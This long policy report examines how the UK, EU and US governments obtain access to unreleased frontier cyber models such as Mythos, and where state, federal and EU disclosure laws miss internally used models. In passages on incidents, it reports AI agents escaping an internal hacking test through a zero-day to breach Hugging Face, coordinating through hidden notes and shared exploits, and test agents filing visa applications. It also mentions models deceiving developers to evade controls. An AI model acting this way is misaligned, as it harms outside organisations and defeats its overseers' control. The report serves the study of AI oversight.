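Britain already had people who could test Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding, according to The Decoder, and it could pay above normal government rates. It had recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that the institute had been giving AI models the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the new model directly with earlier ones. Giving the institute access would therefore quickly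 provide Anthropic with a credible outside assessment.

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but in autumn 2025 it was struggling to hire and had important leadership posts empty. Recruitment lasted months, and candidates took other jobs while they waited. When enforcement began in August 2026, only 36 people were working on it, according to The Next Web.

The British institute also had a working relationship with the companies. By April it had tested at least 16 models, three before public launch. RUSI's analysis suggests that companies hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. It might use a dangerous result against the company that shared it, whereas the British institute would give the company advice. Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, though, so it wasn't refusing to deal with Brussels altogether.

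The companies must also have found Britain's arrangements for handling unreleased models acceptable, although the details aren't public. The EU was still working out its own arrangements in June. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. The Commission's wider capacity for evaluating models will not be ready until 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

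These differences explain what happened in April fairly well, but they explain the later delay less well. In September, ENISA received Astra within about a week, without the new platform. If it could handle Astra safely, a lack of staff or secure computers was probably not the main reason it still lacked Mythos 5. Anthropic's terms and American permission are more likely reasons. On 2 August, the Commission had also gained the power to demand access, but it has not said whether this influenced the agreement.

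### Calls for a European model

The June order strengthened the argument that Europe should have its own advanced AI, which supporters call *technological sovereignty*. Until then, European governments had mostly complained that a private company was choosing who could defend themselves. With the order, another government showed it could cut them off overnight, even from a model already on general sale.

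The Commission presented its Action Plan on 7 July, a week after the order was lifted. The plan says the EU must keep investing in "sovereign advanced AI capabilities", and it offers a competition for security tools and possible help attracting private investment. It also promises a blueprint for structured access, which would guide European organisations in obtaining advanced models. So the EU was preparing to rely on foreign companies for some time.

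Some businesses had already begun to seek domestic alternatives. The French bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with Mistral, a Paris AI company, as it prepared for more powerful cyber models. Britain had the best access of any US ally but evidently did not want to depend on it. A group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for what it called the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

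According to the German Marshall Fund's analysis, full sovereignty is probably neither achievable nor sensible, and Europe will probably use its own systems for national security data and American ones for most commercial work. The cost of catching up supports this view, since training a model like Mythos takes a huge number of advanced chips. Europe would have to buy many of them from Nvidia, an American company, so Washington could restrict the chips instead of the model. A European model would also belong to a company, so European governments could still have to wait for access, though the company would be subject to their laws.

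Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative, and nobody can withdraw one that an agency has already downloaded. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to RUSI. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that held for Mythos, five months of lobbying and negotiation got ENISA a model only a month or two before it could have downloaded one comparable to the Mythos model announced in April. This comparison slightly understates what ENISA gained, because it received Mythos 5, a newer model.

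Some European officials thought Mythos was getting too much attention. At the May hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already using less sophisticated models to patch their software successfully. The Commission's Despina Spanou wanted countries to finish putting existing EU cybersecurity rules into national law. Their concern for basic security was reasonable, but they were also speaking for institutions that had failed to get the model. A month later, the Commission was still negotiating for it.

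The German Marshall Fund's analysis proposes a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over access before a company has to switch anything off. Europe would have leverage because the Netherlands and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. But that leverage would be difficult to use, since restricting those supplies would also slow the companies whose models Europe wants.

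Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that by October Plattner had turned to the companies' conduct. She called their voluntary security commitments inadequate and wanted technical rules establishing who owns an AI system, what it has been told to do and what it is allowed to do. A government could impose such rules on products sold in its own market without obtaining an unreleased model, but it would still need capable testers to check whether companies followed them.

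## How the US government obtains unreleased models

By late 2026 the US government had several ways to get access to models the public could not use. Companies gave CAISI models to test, and from August they could also submit them for a review that President Trump had ordered in June. Agencies could buy access, as other customers do. Officials could also press or order a company to limit who else received its model. None of these methods let the government force a company to hand over a model it preferred to keep to itself.

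| Channel | Who starts it | What the government gets | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | The company, under a standing agreement | A model to test, sometimes with reduced safeguards | Before or after release |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The company, if it wishes | A nearly finished model, for up to 30 days | Before trusted partners get it |
| Purchase and partnership | Usually an agency | A model to use, on terms the company accepts | Whenever the company will supply it |
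| Orders and requests | The White House or the Commerce Department | Influence over who else may use the model | Around the time of release |

### CAISI's testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. If the count starts in August 2024, that is about two evaluations a month.

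A test begins when a company gives CAISI access to a model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026), the company may first reduce or remove the model's safeguards. Otherwise the testers might mainly learn how well the safeguards work.

The agreements also allow CAISI to test models in classified settings, where its staff could presumably try a model on material they would never send to a company, such as the code of a weapons system.

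The agreements are weak because companies control which models the government receives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after their public release. They did not include every leading company or provide for public reports on the tests. By May, five companies had agreements, but Meta still did not. Access is also tied to release, so CAISI might never receive a model that a company uses only for its own research.

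CAISI is small for this job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. It has also struggled to keep a director. In the spring the administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Axios reported that Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, would be acting director. Given this turnover, a company deciding how much to show CAISI might reasonably be unsure who will be running it in three months.

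Outsiders now learn very little from the tests. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials and urged them to let CAISI publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI was still not publishing in November.

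Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Without such reports, a state government or a water company has to rely on what the model's maker chooses to publish.

### The review in Executive Order 14409

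Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to set up a review process, working with other agencies. It has four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a *covered frontier model*.
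2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners get the model early.

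The whole procedure is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not break any rule in the order. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The difference can be weeks. Many of Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview well before the April announcement, and a government review would have had to come earlier still. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer only a weekend and still comply.

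The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether their model will pass the threshold, because the test is classified. The public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria, as it normally would on a federal standard. There are decent reasons for keeping the test secret. A company could train its model to do well or badly on a published test, and the questions might reveal which attacks worry the NSA most.

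Ropes & Gray also notes that it is unusual to put an intelligence agency in charge of judging commercial products. The NSA probably has the best people for the job, but it also uses software flaws for spying, so it has its own interest in being the first to see which flaws a new model can find.

The order provides for access by "the Federal Government" without naming an agency, so the NSA could spend 30 days with a model while CISA had no access to it. Section 2 partly addresses this by giving CISA 30 days to help other agencies, states and infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Trump mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

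CISA's deadline was 2 July, although the agencies had until 1 August to decide which models counted as covered. CISA had received Mythos Preview only about three weeks before its deadline.

Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with other agencies and willing companies. Its members would coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they found and get patches to the people who needed them. This could help a rural hospital more than access to a model would, because few hospitals have anyone who could check a model's findings. The Congressional Research Service warns that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers.

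### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said the voluntary framework was final. It did not disclose the document, the measurements it would use or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials went through the framework with the leading companies the next day. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

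Outsiders know the framework's terms only from leaks, most of them collected by Fortune. It reportedly covers *closed* models, which the public cannot download, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. A mixed group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews.

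Officials reportedly told companies to submit a version as close to launch as possible, not an early *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training. This makes the tests more accurate, since a model can change a great deal in its last weeks of training, but the government also sees the model later. Under this rule, officials would probably not have received the early version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff began using on 24 February.

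Submitted models would stay in high-security environments that log all access in detail. Axios, as quoted by Fortune, reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Fortune took this to mean the company's own employees. If so, the review would be the only channel that reduces the company's own use of a model while the government catches up. A company that relies on its best model to build the next one may not want to give it up for a month, and the simplest way to avoid this is to submit the model late or not at all.

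Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework. Testing before release matters more for them than for closed models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to send them to the NSA. Some American companies that work with open weights could not tell whether they were allowed to submit a model.

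Smaller companies also worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models from the few firms that had been involved. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That overstates the terms known so far, but critics can hardly be more precise about rules that are secret. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued more broadly that the public should not have to take AI safety on faith.

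### Models with no planned release

The 30-day period ends at a planned release, so it never begins for a model the company plans to keep internal. Suppose a company's staff start using a model on day 0 and the company plans to give it to partners on day *R*. The government's access then starts on day *R* − 30 at the earliest, or on day 0 if *R* is less than 30.

This works well for a model that moves quickly to partners. If Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview on 17 March, which roughly fits what the company has said, *R* was 21. A full review could have begun on the first day of internal use if officials had been willing to take an early version.

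The arrangement works much less well when a company waits to release a model. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. If no partner had received the model earlier, a 30-day review would have begun about six months after pretraining ended. If a company never plans a release, the review never starts.

If a company kept a large model for research and sold only smaller ones distilled from it, officials would review the small models, which have release dates, while the large one stayed inside the company. The order covers models under development, so the company could still ask the NSA whether the large model qualified, but it would gain little by asking.

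When a company cancels a release, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, officials may already have seen the model, but the known terms do not specify whether they could keep using it.

An unreleased model can also do damage outside the company that built it, even if no release is planned. Fortune describes an August talk by two OpenAI security researchers about a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The researchers traced it back to early May, when AI agents struggling with their tasks in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents then shared partial exploits and handed tasks to each other. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished its framework only weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, yet kept the framework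 tied to model releases.

### Purchase and partnership

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Through this channel, an agency negotiates a contract with a company to use its model, and can keep the model for as long as the contract lasts.

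The NSA had already shown with Mythos Preview that an agency could use a model that was not on general sale. Trump's memorandum therefore looks partly like an attempt to get other agencies to do the same.

A purchase requires both a willing seller and a willing buyer. The Defense Department was supposed to spread the best models through its ranks, but its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk discouraged their use. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate lawfully. Pentagon officials could argue that a model is not fully controllable if its maker restricts its military uses. Anthropic could reply that it is concerned about autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough.

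A purchasing office can only ask for a model it has heard of, and that model may be outdated by the time the office signs a contract. The NSA moved quickly in April, but most offices do not have its contacts.

The memorandum may help with this indirectly. It tells the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help companies protect their data centres and AI technology. The Congressional Research Service suggests this could include information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support. Companies have reason to want this help because the NSA presumably knows far more than they do about how foreign spies would try to steal a model. Government engineers who help guard a data centre would probably hear about the models inside it, including those with no release date.

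### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department's export-control order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cut off access to the models without giving the government either one. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly establish every user's nationality. Any US agency using them also lost access.

The government lifted the order in steps, so reports can seem to disagree about when it ended. Mythos 5 partly returned first. Fable 5 was still offline the weekend after that, when TechCentral carried a Reuters report that officials were close to allowing Fable 5 back.

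| Date in June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to Project Glasswing members | Released to the public |
| 12 June | Offline for all users | Offline for all users |
| 26 June | Allowed back for selected US organisations | Still offline |
| 30 June | Still limited to approved US organisations | No longer under the order |

The more dangerous version came back first, which makes some sense if the government was mainly concerned about who could use the models, because officials could check a list of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies but not the general public. Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards, so the sequence makes less sense if the concern was what the models could do. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former head of security at Facebook,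 who told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the order had a factual basis.

Commerce issued the order ten days after Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, criticised the administration's "contradictory impulses" on AI regulation in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The two positions are legally compatible, because section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section and does not affect export controls. But a company deciding whether to volunteer for a review would have noticed that the government could also switch off its newest product within days of launch.

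The episode could also make companies less willing to brief officials about their next models. Anthropic had briefed officials early about Mythos Preview, and by June some of Trump's allies were blaming the company for the heightened scrutiny of the whole industry. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, though Sacks conceded there was some truth in the warnings.

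### The launch of GPT-5.6

The government was gentler with OpenAI that month. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

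On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two days later OpenAI opened its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers it did not name.

It is not quite clear how much say the government had over the list. An Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne described the customers as approved by the Trump administration. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral described them as partners whom OpenAI had vetted and whose details it had shared with the authorities. The first account implies that OpenAI needed permission, while under the second it may only have sent officials a list. Altman's comment fits the first account. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like "the idea of the government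 picking the customers".

In a statement on 26 June, the White House described its role more modestly, as continuing to collaborate with AI companies on the challenges of scaling up the technology. This was formally accurate, because the June order gave officials no power to approve a release, but OpenAI delayed its public launch because officials asked it to. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill on AI regulation, objected that appointees were deciding "company by company" who would get the newest model, without any law or oversight.

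Fear of a second export-control order may have made OpenAI more cooperative, but it was probably not the only reason the company cooperated. According to Axios's source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic switched off its models. OpenAI also had reason to hope the restriction would be short. Altman told staff he expected a wider release a couple of weeks later, and the company said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

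For the government, the arrangement had clear advantages over the 12 June order. Officials saw the model before launch, no existing customer lost anything, and OpenAI could still expect to sell the model widely within weeks. But it depended on a few personal contacts and OpenAI's desire to stay on good terms with the White House.

GPT-6 Astra should have been an early test of a more regular process. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, 30 days after the companies met officials at the White House to go through the framework, which left just enough time for a full review. There is no public account of which US agencies tested Astra before its release or what they found. CAISI had stopped publishing by then and the framework was secret, so the public cannot tell whether an agency tested the model thoroughly, though one may well have.

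### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, so the accord is not limited to machines cleverer than people.

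According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met administration officials on 3 December. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety. They would also announce by then how they planned to monitor their models' alignment, including checks that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

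None of these commitments gives an agency a model. An auditor might examine an unreleased model that CAISI or the NSA may never see, but the company hires the auditor and may be able to limit what it examines. The accord could still help the government indirectly if auditors report to officials as well as to the board, though nobody has announced that they will.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its members would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They have 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. MeriTalk (2026) mentions the 120 days alongside the Force's creation on 4 October, which would put the deadline at 1 February 2027.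 Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the Force's adoption of its charter on 15 October, which gives 12 February. The second date seems more likely because Stan gives a specific account of the charter.

At that first meeting the Force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss new laws or rules. It also plans a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk in November, is in charge of building it. Anthropic would therefore be reporting such incidents to one of its main opponents in the government.

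Such reports could reveal models that the government had not heard of. One of the Force's first cases concerned AI agents that Anthropic was testing, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. Clayton cited this case on 17 October to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. A reporting duty would cover a model with no planned release, which the August framework apparently does not. But officials would hear about the model only after something had gone wrong.

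Government officials might hear nothing about a model that behaved well. The National Law Review explains that the voluntary practices CAISI, the NSA and CISA published in October define an incident as a significant action that nobody told the AI agent to take and that breaks the operator's controls. The practices count near misses separately. If a company told a secret model to find thousands of flaws and it did so without breaking any controls, the company would have no incident to report, even though this is the capability the government most needs to know about.

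The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memo dated 13 October. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that its job is to deal with foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse American AI. Its announced tasks do not include obtaining models.

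Officials at CAISI, the renamed centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that this could lead the centre to soften its findings to please the president or the industry. Others thought it might bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget is only $10 million. The people who test the models would also work more closely with those who decide whether to press a company over a release.

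## What the law makes companies disclose

In early December 2026, no federal law required an AI company to tell the US government about a model it was keeping to itself. States were passing their own AI laws, while Congress had still not passed a comprehensive one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California had a disclosure law in force, New York and Illinois had passed similar ones, and the European Union's rules were the most demanding on paper. These rules work less well for a model that only its maker uses, because legislators wrote them mainly for released products.

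### The federal duty that lapsed

For about a year, companies had a federal duty to report on any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The duty came from section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which required the Commerce Department to collect the reports. Companies had to report the training they were doing or planning, who held the model's *weights* (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run the model), how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Because the duty began with training, it covered even models that a company never meant to sell.

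President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes. His Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up only a voluntary review.

Redwood Research guessed that training Mythos took about 10^27 operations, ten times Biden's threshold. Under the old order, the Commerce Department should have known about the training run before Anthropic's staff began using the model in February 2026. It might not have known how good the model was at finding flaws, because a company learns this only by testing. The department would also have had no right to run the model itself.

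### California's quarterly summaries

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that trained an equally capable model with less computing would fall outside the law. The state's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027 on whether the definitions need updating.

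A developer must publish a report on a new model when it *deploys* the model, which under SB 53 means making it available to a third party. Giving a model to CAISI for testing doesn't count, because the law excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. It is less clear whether Anthropic deployed its model when it gave partners access before the April announcement, since the partners were both trying the model out and using it to find flaws.

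A company never has to publish a report on a model that only it uses, but it must publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. It must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and sends to the office in writing. Companies file them through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

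Amendments to the bill removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. For a company just large enough to face the heaviest duties, the new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for each violation.

*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model like Mythos that finds thousands of zero-days for engineers who direct it and check its work may not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition. A careful company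 would probably disclose the skill anyway, since the same model might attack systems on its own, but another company could leave it out and argue that it had complied.

Even a frank summary might not reach the people who defend federal networks. SB 53 lets the state share incident reports and employees' complaints with the federal government, but that clause does not mention summaries about internal use. Another clause requires the emergency office to restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the sharing power more broadly, as applying to reports in general. The narrower reading fits the text better and is consistent with the criticism in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) that some state laws restrict the sharing of this information.

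Employees could also tell the government what a secret model can do. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general or a federal authority. These protections would not obviously cover an engineer who told the NSA about a new model's capabilities only because they thought the agency should know.

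SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal body. If a company had a secret agreement with the NSA, the federal government might know about a model that the company had not disclosed to California.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper examined the act as it stood in January 2026. They found that its provisions on internal use, which require a public framework and confidential quarterly summaries, were nearly identical to California's.

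The main addition in New York's RAISE Act is a register of large developers. A large developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. The state therefore learns which companies to watch, but not which models they have. RAISE also gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, but it has no equivalent of California's protections for whistleblowers. It applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a Californian company might avoid it by keeping a model away from its New York staff.

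Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement starting in 2028. California could have had annual outside audits sooner under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Audits would help because neither California nor New York has an independent way to check what companies report. Their value for the secret model gap depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures could approve its compliance without telling anyone what the model can do.

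### An incident nobody had to report

A real case for the states' incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability.

Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a *critical safety incident*. Three of its four categories require actual harm. One of these covers the theft of a model's weights, for example, but only if the theft leads to death or injury. The fourth category applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and in doing so shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably met the first two conditions,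 but the third was harder to satisfy because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

State officials reached a similar view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

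A spokesperson for the office defended the threshold, saying the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is fair, since too many minor reports would bury the important ones. But leaving out the theft of a model that can break into computers is much harder to justify. Arnold and Llerena also object that officials often need a report to work out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous. A company shouldn't have to establish both before it reports anything.

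A company that must report an incident can say very little. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use.

In August, OpenAI said California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needed to work on.

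### Attempts to override the states

*Pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove some of these duties. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission took the position, in a proposed policy statement, that some state AI laws were already invalid where they conflicted with federal regulation.

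Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. A company that stopped sending summaries to California because of the executive order would take a considerable legal risk.

A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. But on 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

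Trahan's version would also require disclosures and audits concerning AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These requirements could matter more for the secret model gap than the rest of the bill, because such work happens entirely inside a company. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so she may not need his support in the House, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

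### The European Union

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a finished coding tool, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The rules on systems can cover a company's internal tools, because supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service. The rules on models apply when a company places a model on the market, so they seem to leave out a model that never goes on sale.

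Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, narrows this exception. When a company builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Staff usually use a model through such a system, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in regular internal use. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the recital, models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones, should always be subject to the obligations. A Mythos-level model would therefore probably be covered, but a recital only helps to interpret the law, and this interpretation remains untested.

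The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. A company could try to describe months of internal use as development. Kwon and Casper think the exemption ends once staff start using the system for real work. They also argue that a separate exemption, for systems built solely for scientific research, should not cover the use of AI to speed up commercial model development. Both readings are sensible but would be hard to apply. For example, an engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug is both testing it and using it for real work.

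Under the interpretation that Kwon and Casper follow, the Act covers internal use within the EU, so an American company whose staff used a model only in California would have a good argument that the Act did not apply to it.

If the Act does apply, the Commission could learn of the model before training ends. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk (10^25 operations), or after the provider learns that it will. A company that never meant to sell the model might argue that it was not a "provider", because the Act's definition of that word also depends on placing a model on the market.

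The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the law, asks for a detailed report on each model. The report must cover how the company has used the model, including in developing other models (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). But the report is not due until the company places the model on the market. Before then, the Commission mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures. Signatories must also report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, so in this respect the code covers more than the American laws.

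### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper trace the weaknesses in all these laws to product safety regulation, where a company develops something, shows that it is safe and then sells it. They identify three gaps that appear when the company keeps the product for its own use.

**Unclear scope.** SB 53 and RAISE require a company's framework to explain how the company reviews risks before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours they spend on it, or how much of the company's work depends on it. If the measure is the number of staff, twenty security engineers using a model to search for software flaws might count as a small trial, even if they found more flaws than any other team in the industry.

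The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its main sanction for not complying is a ban on deploying the model, which means releasing it outside the company. The ban would have no effect on a company that had no plans to release its model.

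**One-off assessment of systems that keep changing.** A company can train an internal model further, connect it to new tools or combine it with other models at any time. Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January and modifies every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The EU code requires an update when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined its safety case, but the company makes that judgement.

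A summary based on the April version of Mythos Preview would have been misleading within weeks, because by May a newer version could complete a simulated attack that the April version could not.

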